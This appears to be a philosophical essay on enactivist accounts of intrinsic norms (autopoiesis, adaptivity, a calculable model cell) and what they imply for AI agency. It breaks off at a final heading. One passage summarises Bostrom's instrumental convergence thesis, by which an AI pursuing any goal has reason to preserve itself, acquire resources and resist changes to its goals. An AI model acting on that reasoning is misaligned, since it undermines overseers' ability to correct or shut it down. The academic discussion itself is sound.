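# Enactivist accounts of self-generated norms and what they imply for artificial agents

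## What enactivists claim and what it could mean for AI

Enactivism is the view that cognition is the activity of a living, self-maintaining body. It grew out of biology in the 1970s and got its name in 1991. It matters for artificial intelligence because its defenders think living things set their own standards of success and failure, while machines get theirs from people.

A coffee machine that heats water but no longer pumps it through the grounds is broken only relative to what someone wants from it. An owner who uses it to heat water for tea has nothing to complain about, and if nobody wanted hot drinks, there would be no fact about whether the machine works. By contrast, enactivists hold that starvation is bad for a bacterium whatever anyone wants, because the bacterium will fall apart without food. On their view, this is true even if a doctor is glad that it is starving.

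A norm here is a standard of success or failure. A derived norm is one that a designer, user or observer applies to a system, such as the coffee machine. An intrinsic norm arises from the system's own organisation, and enactivists hold that the bacterium has one.

Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, trace the difference to how a thing's effects contribute to its existence. Coffee machines exist because of what they do, but this depends on people with purposes of their own, who build them to get coffee. The coffee itself does nothing to build the machine. A bacterium's activity rebuilds the bacterium, so the loop between its effects and its existence closes inside its own boundary.

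Enactivists need a further argument to show that a loop of causes sets a standard the bacterium can meet or miss. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, think that enactivists have not supplied one.

### Where the view comes from

Enactivist accounts started from the work of two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. According to *Life and mind* (Thompson, 2004), Maturana proposed in 1970 that every living system is a cognitive system, with or without a nervous system. By cognition he meant effective conduct in the situations an organism can meet, and he did not think this required an inner picture of an independent world. Maturana and Varela then looked for the organisation that all living things share, and called it autopoiesis.

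In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) wrote that purpose, aim and function belong to an observer's description of a machine, not to the machine's organisation, and they counted living things as machines. By that standard, the bacterium has no more purpose of its own than the coffee machine, and its starving is bad only in the biologist's description. Enactivists departed from this original theory when they later claimed that organisms generate norms.

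The word "enaction" comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Varela wrote with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They described organisms as bringing forth, through their own activity, the features of the world that matter to them, and they criticized the view of the mind as a computer that builds and manipulates inner representations. Ward, Silverman and Villalobos (2017), in *Introduction*, point out that the book never uses the word "autopoiesis" and refers to autonomy instead. Varela, Thompson and Rosch used the robots of the MIT engineer Rodney Brooks as an example of enactive cognitive science, because the robots got around by constantly interacting with their surroundings, without a detailed inner model.

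Two later works gave the account of norms its present form. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production was not enough for cognition and added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect and counteract drift towards the limits of the conditions it can survive. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) is the fullest statement of the account. Both now treat autopoiesis as at most a necessary ingredient, so some of their allies dislike the label "autopoietic enactivism", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran prefers "autonomist".

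Other views called enactivist do not rely on autopoiesis. Sensorimotor enactivists, such as Alva Noë and Kevin O'Regan, explain perceptual experience by a perceiver's practical grasp of how sensations change with movement. Radical enactivists, chiefly Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, want to explain basic forms of mind without appealing to mental content. According to *What Is Enactivism?* (2026), "enactivism" is usually an umbrella term for all approaches that stress recurrent loops of sensing and moving.

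The differences matter for AI. Ward and colleagues report that O'Regan completely rejects the framework of autonomy and norms, and thinks a machine without biological life could perceive and be conscious. The claims about self-generated norms come from the branch of enactivism that builds on autopoiesis, and "enactivism" below refers only to that branch.

### Autopoiesis and operational closure

Autopoiesis, literally "self-production", is the organisation of a system whose processes keep producing the components that carry out those processes and set the system apart as a unit. Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components, where the components meet two conditions:

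1. Through their interactions and transformations, they continuously regenerate the network of processes that produced them.
2. They make the network a concrete unit in the space in which they exist, by marking out where it is realised.

A single cell meets both conditions. It meets the first because its reactions turn nutrients into enzymes, among other things, and the enzymes drive the reactions. It meets the second because the reactions also make the molecules of the membrane, which separates the cell from the surrounding fluid. Thompson lists the same idea as three criteria: the system has a boundary, a network of molecular reactions takes place inside it, and the network produces and regenerates both itself and the boundary.

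Maturana and Varela use a car and a crystal to show what the definition excludes. Many processes go on in a car, but none of them makes its pistons or tyres. A factory makes those, and the factory is not part of how the car runs. They call machines that produce something other than themselves allopoietic, and the coffee machine is one. A crystal is excluded because what makes it a crystal is the spatial arrangement of its parts, which is not a process of production.

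They deliberately called living things "machines", meaning systems defined by the relations among their components. The components could be anything able to generate those relations. They also thought that people could in principle design a living system, and they dismissed as "nonsense" the fear that life would then lose its beauty. So the theory that enactivists inherited did not rule out artificial life in general.

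Operational closure is a broader notion. A network is operationally closed when each of its processes depends on, and helps sustain, other processes in the network. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps molecules concentrated enough for reactions to run, and the reactions produce new membrane molecules to replace those that decay. Losing either the membrane or the reactions would therefore lead to the loss of the other.

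The definition also determines what lies outside the network. A plant cell needs sunlight, but nothing in the cell keeps the sun burning, so sunlight counts as an outside influence. The network's boundary need not be the animal's skin. Di Paolo and his co-authors, as cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, give the example of insects and spiders that trap air bubbles in their abdominal hair and breathe from them underwater. They count the bubble as one of the conditions by which the animal keeps itself going while submerged.

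A system with "closure" still exchanges matter with its surroundings. A cell constantly takes in food and gives off waste, and Thompson stresses that it has to, because its organisation stays the same only if its matter keeps changing. Closure also requires more than a cycle. Water evaporates, condenses, falls as rain and evaporates again, but nobody wants to credit the water cycle with norms. Gambarotto and Mossio argue that outside conditions are enough to drive that cycle, whereas a living system depends on structures such as the membrane, which channel the flow of matter and energy and exist only because the system keeps renewing them.

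Every autopoietic system is operationally closed, but not every operationally closed system is autopoietic, because processes can sustain one another without producing one another's material parts. The examples of operational closure that Villalobos and Ward collect from the enactive literature include nervous systems, immune systems and ecosystems. How much this broader category matters depends on whether an intrinsic norm requires self-production in the full chemical sense or only some kind of closure.

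### Two theses about final goals

A final goal is something a system pursues as an end in itself, not as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, defended two theses about final goals.

The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could excel at all of these and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on one island. He allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system might not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that anyone could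 easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing.

According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, so it has a reason to preserve itself, even if its designers placed no value on its survival. More energy and computers would also help, so it has a reason to gather resources. The other intermediate goals Bostrom lists are keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning and developing better technology. For software that can copy itself, he suggests, preserving the goal may matter much more than preserving a particular body.

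Bostrom and the enactivists both connect agency with self-preservation, but Bostrom starts from a goal. In his example, an AI built to calculate pi has a reason to stay in existence because there are digits to calculate. Enactivists start from self-preservation. A bacterium has to keep producing itself to exist at all, and on the enactive account sugar matters to it only for that reason.

### Three claims about AI

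An agent in the enactive sense is a self-produced individual that regulates its dealings with its surroundings by its own intrinsic norms. Someone who accepts this definition might draw any of three conclusions about AI:

- The weak claim: current AI systems are not agents in the enactive sense.
- The in-principle claim: no system that only runs a program could be an agent in the enactive sense.
- The strong claim: no genuine agent could have its final goals fixed from outside, so advanced AI that is an agent could not either.

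Without further premises, a person can consistently accept any one of the three claims and reject either of the others. A reader convinced by the bacterium example may still be inclined to accept all three.

Someone can accept the weak claim because today's systems do not produce themselves, yet reject the in-principle claim because they expect that a good enough simulated organism would. This position has some support in the enactivist tradition. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) presented a computer simulation of a minimal system that was meant to satisfy the conditions for autopoietic organisation. The weak claim is compatible with treating the simulation either as an autopoietic system or as only a depiction of one.

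Specialists still disagree about how much it matters what a system is made of. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis is possible only where components can transform and take part in processes as molecules do. That seems to count against software, though showing that no computational process could qualify would take a further argument. In a 2025 dissertation, Goncalves reads autopoietic enactivism as a biologically grounded kind of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system's parts do and not on what they are made of. On that reading, it would be odd if the in-principle claim followed from the definition of an agent alone.

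The reverse inference requires less additional support. If no system that only runs a program could be an agent, then current AI systems are not agents, provided that they only run programs. Most people would grant that this is all a chatbot does. But someone could accept the in-principle claim and still deny that a robot with motors, a battery and a body that wears out only runs a program.

The strong claim is about where an agent's goals can come from, whereas the weak and in-principle claims are about which systems are agents. Someone could accept the weak and in-principle claims but reject the strong one. They might think that only real chemistry can produce an agent, so no program could ever be one, but that a chemist who built a cell from scratch could choose what it would pursue. Someone else could accept the strong claim but reject the in-principle one, holding that a program might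 become an agent and that its final goals would then have to be its own. The strong claim is also compatible with the view that some current AI systems are already agents, in which case their makers would have failed to fix their final goals, whatever they had intended.

Of the three, only the strong claim comes close to conflicting with the orthogonality thesis, and even it does not directly contradict the thesis. Bostrom's thesis is about which goals can be combined with which levels of intelligence, not how a system acquired its goals. An agent might pursue paperclips as a final goal without anyone having given it that goal, and then both could be true. Bostrom also allows for systems that have nothing like human beliefs and desires, which he is willing to call optimisation processes. Such a system might fail every enactive test for agency and still be very good at achieving whatever end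 its construction directs it towards.

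## How self-production is said to create a norm

Enactivists argue that because living things produce themselves, things can go well or badly for them. Immanuel Kant described living things as self-producing in 1790 but would not draw this conclusion. Hans Jonas drew it from reflections on metabolism in the decades after the Second World War. Maturana and Varela rejected it in their original theory of autopoiesis, but Varela accepted it near the end of his life. Di Paolo later introduced the concept of adaptivity to repair Varela's argument.

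### Kant's natural purposes

Kant's discussion of purpose in nature takes up the second half of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. His contemporaries liked to ask whether one thing in nature existed for the use of another, for instance whether God had made rivers for people to travel on. Weber and Varela (2002) report in *Life after Kant* that Kant firmly rejected such explanations because they credit nature with ends that nobody can show it to have. He was interested instead in purpose within a single organism.

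Kant wrote that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". His example was a tree, which grows leaves that in turn feed it, so each part exists by means of the others and for their sake. The parts of a watch also work for one another, since one wheel turns the next, but no wheel makes another wheel, and a watch cannot replace a part it loses.

Organisms did not fit Kant's idea of a scientific explanation. On the reading that Gambarotto and Mossio follow, he thought that mechanical explanations always treat the parts as causes and the whole as their effect. In a tree, the whole seems to determine the parts as well. A craftsman's plan of a whole watch similarly guides how he shapes its wheels, but nobody plans a tree. Kant therefore faced a tension between the principle that he should judge all material things by mechanical laws alone and the principle that these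 laws were not enough for judging some of them.

Kant dealt with the conflict by locating purpose in human judgement. People cannot understand a tree unless they treat it as though it had a purpose, but this does not entitle them to say that it really has one. Many biologists now regard talk of purpose as shorthand that they could in principle replace with a description of causes. Weber and Varela stress that Kant, by contrast, thought human beings could never replace it, and that no "Newton" would ever explain even a blade of grass by mechanics.

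Darwin is the obvious candidate for that Newton, since natural selection explains why organisms look designed when nobody designed them. Gambarotto and Mossio answer that selection does not address Kant's problem, because it can only operate on organisms that are already keeping themselves alive. Why bacteria have the equipment to find sugar does seem to be a different question from what makes sugar good for a particular bacterium now. A Darwinian may still think that answering the first question also answers the second, since the bacterium inherited everything that makes it act as though it wanted to live.

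### Jonas on metabolism

Jonas, a German-born philosopher, took the circle that Kant described to be a real feature of organisms. As Weber and Varela present him, he saw metabolism as the defining mark of life. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an animal would soon die if its metabolism did not constantly replace the matter it is made of with new matter from outside. For organisms, "their activity as such is their being", meaning that they exist only because of what they do.

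Jonas thought this put organisms in a paradoxical position. An organism is independent of any particular matter, and it would be dead if it ever became identical with the matter inside it at one moment. Jonas called this independence a kind of freedom, but the organism has it only as long as new matter keeps arriving, which is not guaranteed. Enactivists now use "precariousness" for this condition, in which a self-maintaining system falls apart unless it keeps acting.

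Jonas went on to say that an organism is concerned for its own existence. In his phrase, life says "Yes!" to itself, and he held that this brought value into an otherwise indifferent universe. Part of his evidence was first-personal. People are organisms, and they know from the inside what it is like to need things, make an effort and want to go on living. When they watch a bacterium swim away from a harmful chemical, they can recognise something they know from their own case. Jonas concluded that only a living being can know what life is.

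Someone could agree that a bacterium exists only through its own activity and still doubt that it has any concern about existing. Enactivists who rely on Jonas need to show that the concern follows from the activity.

### How Varela brought purpose back

The theory of autopoiesis describes much the same circle in the language of cell biology, but Maturana and Varela originally treated purpose as something an observer attributes to the system, and Maturana never changed his mind. According to Villalobos and Ward, he held that the structure of every physical system, living or not, determines how it will change. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music but does not specify how the machine plays it. In this sense, a tape recorder determines itself just as much as a cell does, so self-determination cannot be what distinguishes living things.

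On Maturana's view, circular organisation does not give cells a purpose. Villalobos and Ward compare an arrow, which has a start, an end and something it points at, with a circle, which has none of these. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, how it moves depends on what it senses, and what it senses depends on how it moves. An observer may describe the sugar as the goal and the swimming as the means, but Maturana holds that nothing in the loop itself makes the sugar a goal. He also holds that for the bacterium, as a closed system, there is not even a difference between inside and outside.

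Varela came to disagree. In *Life after Kant*, published after his death in 2001, he and the biologist and philosopher Andreas Weber argue that Jonas had understood what organisms are but lacked a scientific theory of how matter could organise itself in that way. They think autopoiesis is that theory. Jonas's work, in turn, gives the theory the account of value that Maturana and Varela had left out.

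Weber and Varela hold that every self-producing system has two purposes. The basic one is to maintain its own identity. The second follows from the first, because the system has to deal with its surroundings in ways that maintain that identity. Some things attract it, others repel it, and most have no significance for it. In this way, they say, an organism turns a neutral environment into a meaningful world. Enactivists call it sense-making when an organism treats things in its surroundings as good or bad for itself.

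Enactivists use sucrose as an example. It becomes food when a bacterium swims towards more of it and uses it to keep itself going; nothing about the molecule on its own makes it food. But the bacterium does not determine the chemistry that lets sucrose form gradients and pass through membranes, and its world depends on such regularities.

Weber and Varela apply the argument to single cells first. They do not think a multicellular animal is itself autopoietic, because its organisation does not follow the same principles of self-construction. They say such an animal gets its autonomy and its capacity for sense-making through its nervous system, and leave the details to other works.

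A chemist could describe the loop of metabolism and membrane without mentioning meaning or value, and Weber and Varela accept this. They insist that the loop also sets up a point of view, which is why they refuse to treat autopoiesis as just another mechanism of self-organisation. But they offer little argument for the point of view beyond saying that it comes with self-production inevitably. Di Paolo looked closely at this step in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). As he reconstructs it, their inference goes like this:

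1. By producing itself, a system defines a unit and also a norm, which is to keep that unit going.
2. The system evaluates its encounters with its surroundings by that norm.
3. So the system engages in sense-making.

He accepted that self-production defines a norm and that a system that evaluates its encounters by that norm would be making sense of them, but he denied that producing itself is enough for a system to evaluate anything.

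### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since at any given time a cell's processes either are still regenerating the network that produces them or have stopped. If the only norm is to be autopoietic, a healthy cell and a cell that will be dead in an hour meet it equally well, and the dying cell's decline doesn't violate the norm until autopoiesis stops.

A biologist can see that the dying cell is nearing the limit of its viability, which is the range of internal states and outside conditions in which it can go on maintaining itself. Weber and Varela said that the cell itself does the evaluating. But a self-producing cell could in principle be sturdy enough to survive many kinds of shocks without anything in it responding to the difference between safety and danger. Sugar would then be good for the cell in the sense that the biologist could note that it helps, but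 the cell would not be treating sugar as good.

Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity. He defined it as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings, so that two things happen when it gets close enough to the limit of its viability:

1. The system distinguishes tendencies that take it towards the limit from tendencies that take it away, and acts on them differently.
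2. As a result, it turns tendencies of the dangerous kind into safe ones, or at least brings them closer to being safe, and so does not go over the limit.

A bacterium in water with little sugar needs energy to repair its membrane, and if its reserves fall below a limit, the repairs will stop. It alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a new direction. When swimming brings it more sugar, it keeps going for longer, and when the sugar declines, it tumbles sooner. Provided that more sugar means moving away from the limit, the difference between these two responses meets the first condition. The bacterium meets the second because the swimming takes it to where its reserves start to recover.

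Suppose a molecule fitted the bacterium's sugar receptors but the bacterium could not digest it. The bacterium would climb a gradient of this useless substance as readily as a gradient of sugar, and starve at the top. An enactivist could say that the bacterium had made a mistake, and that we should expect a system with norms to be capable of mistakes. A critic could say that the bacterium was only ever tracking a chemical and had never monitored its viability. Di Paolo's definition does not settle how closely what a system detects must be connected with its survival. Barandiaran and the modeller Matthew Egbert later avoided some of this vagueness by working with a model cell whose norm can be calculated.

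To treat things as good or bad for itself, a system must both monitor its condition and regulate it. Imagine a cell in which a certain molecule builds up as energy runs out but has no further effects. The cell would die just as quickly without the molecule. Now imagine a cell that always swims in a straight line and happens to live where this takes it to food. Its swimming keeps it alive, but it would swim the same way towards poison. Neither cell meets both conditions. A cell monitors its condition, in the sense meant here, if something in it changes as danger grows and that change affects what the cell does in response. This does not require a nervous system or an inner picture of the danger.

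A thermostat also monitors and regulates, turning on the heating when the temperature falls below the setting. But its owner chose the setting, and the thermostat will not fall apart if the room gets cold. So Di Paolo's account needs self-production as well as adaptivity. Self-production explains why certain limits are the system's own, and adaptivity explains how the system can respond to those limits before it reaches them.

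Di Paolo also used adaptivity to distinguish behaviour from merely being affected. A current may carry a bacterium to a patch of sugar and save its life, but the bacterium does not regulate this change in its relation to its surroundings, as it does when it swims there. On his account, only the swimming is behaviour, even if the bacterium ends up in the same place and condition either way.

Adaptivity also allows for degrees. A cell can be alive but in poor health if it can still counteract some threats but can no longer counteract others. Because adaptivity is defined by where a tendency is heading, an adaptive system responds to dangers that have not yet arrived. Autopoiesis alone involves no reference to the future, since it depends only on whether the cell is producing itself at each moment.

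### From facts to norms

In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. The enactivist argument looks like another example. A bacterium falls apart without sugar, but it does not obviously follow that it ought to find sugar, or that anything has gone wrong if it fails to, since nobody thinks a sandcastle has failed at anything when it falls apart in the tide.

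The usual answer appeals to an organism's conditions of existence. Gambarotto and Mossio argue that because a bacterium's own activity rebuilds it, we can legitimately regard the conditions under which it can exist as the goal of that activity. This reasoning doesn't apply to a sandcastle, which does nothing to keep itself standing. On this view, an intact membrane is a standard for the bacterium because the bacterium's existence depends on it, not because biologists impose it.

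Gambarotto and Mossio add that their account does not require future events to cause present ones. The sugar a bacterium will absorb in a minute does not cause it to move now. Earlier repairs explain why the cell exists now, and its existing now explains how it can make later repairs, so causes still come before their effects. They also deny relying on intentions or a mysterious life force.

This clearly supports the conditional claim that the bacterium must find sugar if it is to go on existing. Hume could still ask why it should go on existing. The coffee machine's goal comes from its owner, who wants coffee. Enactivists can say that the bacterium's goal comes from its own activity, which keeps the bacterium in existence and depends on its continuing to exist. This would not show that anyone has a reason to feed the bacterium, or that its survival is morally good. But enactivists need to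 show only that the bacterium can succeed or fail regardless of what anyone wants.

A more awkward problem is that if the standard is simply to exist, whatever falls short of it is no longer there to have failed. A dead bacterium is not a bacterium that is doing badly. This seems to me the point at which adaptivity does most for the argument

A starving bacterium that keeps swimming away from sugar is still alive, but it is doing something badly. This suggests that Di Paolo may have conceded too much when he accepted that self-production defines a norm on its own.

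A different objection comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Wittgenstein argued that there is a rule only where following it differs from seeming to follow it, and that a person cannot draw this distinction alone, since whatever seemed right to them would count as right. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015), in *Enactivism, action and normativity*, apply these considerations to enactivism and criticise its attempt to explain norms without reference to social life. Enactivists can reply that, at least for bacteria, the difference between seeming good and being good exists without a community to enforce it. A bacterium that swims towards something poisonous dies, however attractive the poison was to it. Whether that is enough for a norm depends on what "norm" means. It may be enough for a standard of success or failure, while falling well short of a rule that someone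 could cite or be blamed for breaking.

### Candle flames and human feelings

Non-living things also have conditions of existence. Villalobos and Ward point out that a candle flame keeps burning only as long as it gets oxygen or another gas that supports combustion, which argon and nitrogen do not. The flame therefore interacts selectively with its surroundings in ways that keep it going, and it and the surrounding gases alter each other. Yet nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen. Villalobos and Ward ask why circular organisation and selective interaction should create a purpose together if neither does so alone.

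One reply is that the flame fails the test Gambarotto and Mossio use to exclude the water cycle, because it does not renew the structures it depends on. The wick channels melted wax to the flame, but the flame did not make the wick and gradually destroys it.

Adaptivity provides another reply. A flame that is running out of oxygen dims, but nothing in it detects the shortage and acts to end it. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity but say they will not discuss it, so their example does not refute Di Paolo's version of the argument.

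They could still ask the same question about the new ingredient. Detecting a shortage and swimming elsewhere are two more causal processes, and it is fair to ask why adding them should produce a purpose. I think enactivists have to answer that this is what having a purpose is.

Gambarotto and Mossio find a precedent for this attitude in Hegel. Kant had treated purpose as something science struggles to explain, but on their reading Hegel treated it as something science uses to explain other things. This will not satisfy a critic who wants purpose derived from processes that have no purpose.

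Jonas could also answer such a critic by appealing to our own experience of being alive. Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, argue that enactivists cannot use this appeal. Jonas projected features of human experience onto the rest of life, and so credited every organism with an early form of concern for its own survival and desire for what promotes its well-being. According to Villalobos and Ward, he understood that his project rested on an anthropomorphic assumption, and that this assumption conflicts with the rule of scientific method that forbids unexplained purposes in nature. The conflict is a bigger problem for enactivists than it was for Jonas, because they want to found a new approach to cognitive science. Villalobos and Ward conclude that enactivists can either drop the inference from human experience to the experience of all organisms or describe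 a kind of science that has room for it.

Published replies to the article differed. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* rejects the charge, arguing that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically and, if anything, pay too little attention to human experience. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* takes something like the second option, suggesting that a modern form of anthropomorphism may be compatible with today's life sciences, which themselves use varied methods. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that the alternative Villalobos and Ward base on Maturana's work is open to the same charge.

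The charge is serious against Weber and Varela, who say openly that we understand purpose in other creatures from the evidence of our own. It is weaker against Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, which refers to tendencies, limits and regulation but not to feelings. An enactivist could therefore take the first option and keep most of the account, but "concern" would become a figure of speech when applied to bacteria. Sugar would still be good for a bacterium by a standard that comes from its own organisation, but there would no longer be any reason to think that the bacterium minds going without.

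### A norm that only forbids

If the derivation succeeds, a self-producing system has a norm of its own. Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that this norm gives the system very little guidance. It requires the system to stay within its range of viability but does not distinguish between options within that range. For example, a well-fed dog may have a clear preference between sleeping in the sun and chasing a ball, but if both are equally safe, the norm does not rank one above the other.

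Barrett traces this to *The Embodied Mind*. Varela, Thompson and Rosch rejected the idea that evolution pushes organisms towards the best possible design. They thought survival rules out only what does not work and leaves organisms free to live in any way that is good enough. This suited their view that organisms are autonomous, because an optimum would be a standard from outside. It also meant their theory had no positive values.

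Weber and Varela seem to want more than a norm against dying. They quote Jonas's remark that if permanence were what mattered, life should never have begun, and they describe self-maintenance as self-affirmation. But Barrett finds it hard to tell whether they have gone beyond such a norm, and doubts that precariousness gives them grounds for doing so. The fact that a thing might perish explains why it has something to avoid, but not what it has to look forward to.

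Adaptivity answers the complaint that self-production distinguishes only between living and dead, because it allows one living system to be doing better than another. A bacterium whose reserves are recovering is doing better than one whose reserves are running out. But Di Paolo's definition applies only when a system is close enough to the limit of its viability, and it makes no distinctions further inside that limit. Barrett notes that if behaviour is regulation with respect to viability, then whatever an organism does while it is safe seems not to count as behaviour. For example, a dog would be behaving when it fled from a car but not when it chased a ball.

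The ranking could be extended to activities that do not immediately affect survival, since almost any activity makes some difference to an animal's chances in the long run. Chasing balls, for example, keeps a dog fit, and a fit dog is more likely to escape the next car. However, this ranks activities only by how much they contribute to staying alive, and Barrett's complaint was that enjoyment and creativity do not look like ways of staying alive. Growth is a problem for the same reason. On Barrett's reading of Di Paolo, an adaptive system aims to restore the identity it had, never to create a new version of itself, and any improvement that results is luck.

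Di Paolo and his colleagues have also proposed that one organism can contain several self-maintaining individuals, each with its own conditions for persisting. Barrett allows that this enriches the account considerably, because an animal could then have several, possibly conflicting, things to protect. Each individual would still value only its own persistence. Barrett concludes that enactivists may have to revise their basic idea of value as the stable persistence of an identity, but is unsure whether they could adopt positive values without giving up autonomy. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the missing norms in behaviour itself, in how an infant's goals and patterns of perception and movement fit together or clash.

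## A model cell whose norm can be calculated

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity refers to the limits of a cell's viability but doesn't specify them. In *Norm-establishing and norm-following in autonomous agency* (accepted in 2012 and usually cited as 2014), Barandiaran and Egbert presented a simulated cell whose limits can be calculated with school algebra.

They wanted to fix two faults in earlier work. The first was that modellers set the limits for survival themselves. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby had described an organism as a set of changing quantities, some of which must stay within physiological limits if it is to survive. Modellers now call these essential variables, and body temperature is an example. McShaffrey and Beer (2026) note in *Viability Space Decomposition* that adding such limits to a model can be as easy as setting a threshold. But a programmer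 who decides that a simulated animal dies when its energy falls below 10 has supplied its standard of success from outside. The second fault was that with only a threshold, as Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, "You are doing OK until you die," so the model cannot represent an animal that is alive but doing badly.

The second fault was that modellers treated the origin of norms separately from the behaviour that follows them. A model of self-producing chemistry might include no behaviour, and a model of foraging might begin with an energy level that the modeller had declared good. Barandiaran and Egbert put a metabolism and a way of swimming into the same model cell, so that the metabolism would set a norm for the swimming.

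### The chemistry in one equation

The cell contains a metabolite, A, and gets food, F, from its surroundings. It has two reactions:

- 2A + F ↔ 3A
- A → waste

In the first, two molecules of A turn a molecule of food into a third A. Chemists call this autocatalysis, because the product helps to make more of itself. The reaction can also run backwards. In the second, A decays. If A and F also stand for the amounts present, A changes at this rate:

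dA/dt = −k_b A³/6 + k_f F A²/2 − k_d A

The middle term is the gain. Making a new A takes a pair of existing ones, and the number of possible pairs is roughly A²/2. The first term is the loss when the reaction runs backwards, which takes three molecules of A, and there are roughly A³/6 ways to pick three. The last term is decay, which is simply proportional to how much A there is. The constants set the speed of each process. Barandiaran and Egbert used k_b = 0.45 and k_f = k_d = 1, which gives:

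dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

At a food level of 1.4, in the model's arbitrary units, a cell with A = 1 shrinks because it has too few pairs to replace what decays. A cell with A = 4 grows. A cell with A = 9 shrinks because the backward reaction is so fast. The cell holds steady only where the three terms cancel out, which happens at A = 0 and where 0.075A² − 0.5FA + 1 = 0. At this food level, the solutions to that equation are A ≈ 1.76 and A ≈ 7.57.

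These steady states respond differently to a small disturbance. A cell at 7.57 returns there if something adds or removes a little A, and an empty cell that gains a trace of A loses it again. But 1.76 is a tipping point, so a cell slightly above it grows towards 7.57 and one slightly below it shrinks towards zero.

With less food, the tipping point and the living state move closer together. They meet at A ≈ 3.65 when F ≈ 1.095. Below that food level the quadratic has no real solution, so death is the only stable state, however much A the cell starts with.

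The values 1.76 and 1.095 follow from the model's reactions and their speeds. Since neither was entered directly, the complaint about limits drawn by hand does not apply to them.

### Safe, in danger and beyond help

Barandiaran and Egbert used the tipping point to divide the possible combinations of food and metabolite into regions:

| Region | What happens to the cell | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if the food level stays as it is | F = 1.4, A = 4 |
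| Precarious | It will die if the food level stays as it is, but more food could save it | F = 1, A = 4 |
| Terminal | It is still alive, but no available increase in food could save it | A = 0.5, where food cannot rise above 2 |
| Dead | Its metabolism has stopped | A = 0 |

A cell can therefore be precarious while it still looks well fed. Suppose a cell has settled at 7.57 and food suddenly drops from 1.4 to 1. The cell becomes precarious at once, although it has lost nothing yet. According to the equation, it takes about 5.3 units of time to fall to 1.76. Until then, restoring food to 1.4 would save it. After that, it would need a food level above 1.4.

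The precarious region allows for degrees of need, which a bare threshold does not. Barandiaran and Egbert introduced the normative field to measure this need. For each point in the region, it gives the smallest steady rise in food that would save the cell. With food at 1, a cell whose A has fallen to about 2.6 needs food to rise by at least 0.1 per unit of time, and a cell whose A has fallen to about 2.1 needs at least 0.2.

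The norm is a rate rather than a total amount of food. Barandiaran explains that organisms can rarely go from having none of what they need to having all of it in one jump. If they could, a hungry animal could put off eating until just before its decline became irreversible without doing anything wrong. A rate applies even when the animal is only somewhat hungry, though it requires little then. The norm is also a minimum. More food might be better for the cell, but the field does not require it, and in the viable region the field requires no change at all.

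### Swimming towards food

To connect the norm with behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert gave the cell a mechanism for climbing food gradients. As the cell swims, F changes, which affects what happens to A. Barandiaran and Egbert count behaviour as norm-following when its effect correlates positively with the normative field. A starving cell therefore follows its norm when it swims up the gradient and goes against it when it swims down.

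In this model, following the norm is different from surviving. A cell may swim in the right direction but die because it swims too slowly. Another may swim the wrong way for a while, and so fail by its own standard while still alive, then turn round and survive.

The definition ignores how the cell detects food, which affects how easily the cell can be fooled. If its swimming depends on the food outside, an indigestible molecule that fits its receptors could fool it. If its swimming depends instead on its own metabolite A, it changes direction when A runs down. The indigestible molecule would not fool this cell for long, because it would not raise A. An enactivist who wants the cell to respond to its own condition should prefer the second arrangement.

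Even so, A is an imperfect guide. If A is rising, the equation implies that the cell is safe as long as food stays the same. If A is falling, the cell may be starving, or it may only be losing a surplus, like the cell with A = 9 when food is at 1.4. The amount of A isn't enough either, since a cell at A = 4 is safe with food at 1.4 and doomed with food at 1. *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators*, a 2018 article, addresses this general problem. It describes ways to quantify viability and uses information theory to rate indicators, which are measurable quantities that vary with viability and so help to predict it.

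Another problem with defining norm-following by its effects is that lucky behaviour seems to qualify. Di Paolo's conditions rule out a cell that always swims straight and happens to meet food, but its behaviour correlates with the field for as long as its luck lasts. Barandiaran replies to a similar worry with the case of a farmer who gives brown-eyed rabbits extra food because their eyes remind her of an old girlfriend. Brown eyes then help a rabbit to survive, but he denies that this is their function, because a trait has a function only if the rest of the organism depends on it to operate in that way. This requirement excludes the rabbits' eyes, but it less clearly excludes the cell's swimming, because the cell's metabolism does depend on the swimming to bring it food.

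### What the modellers still chose

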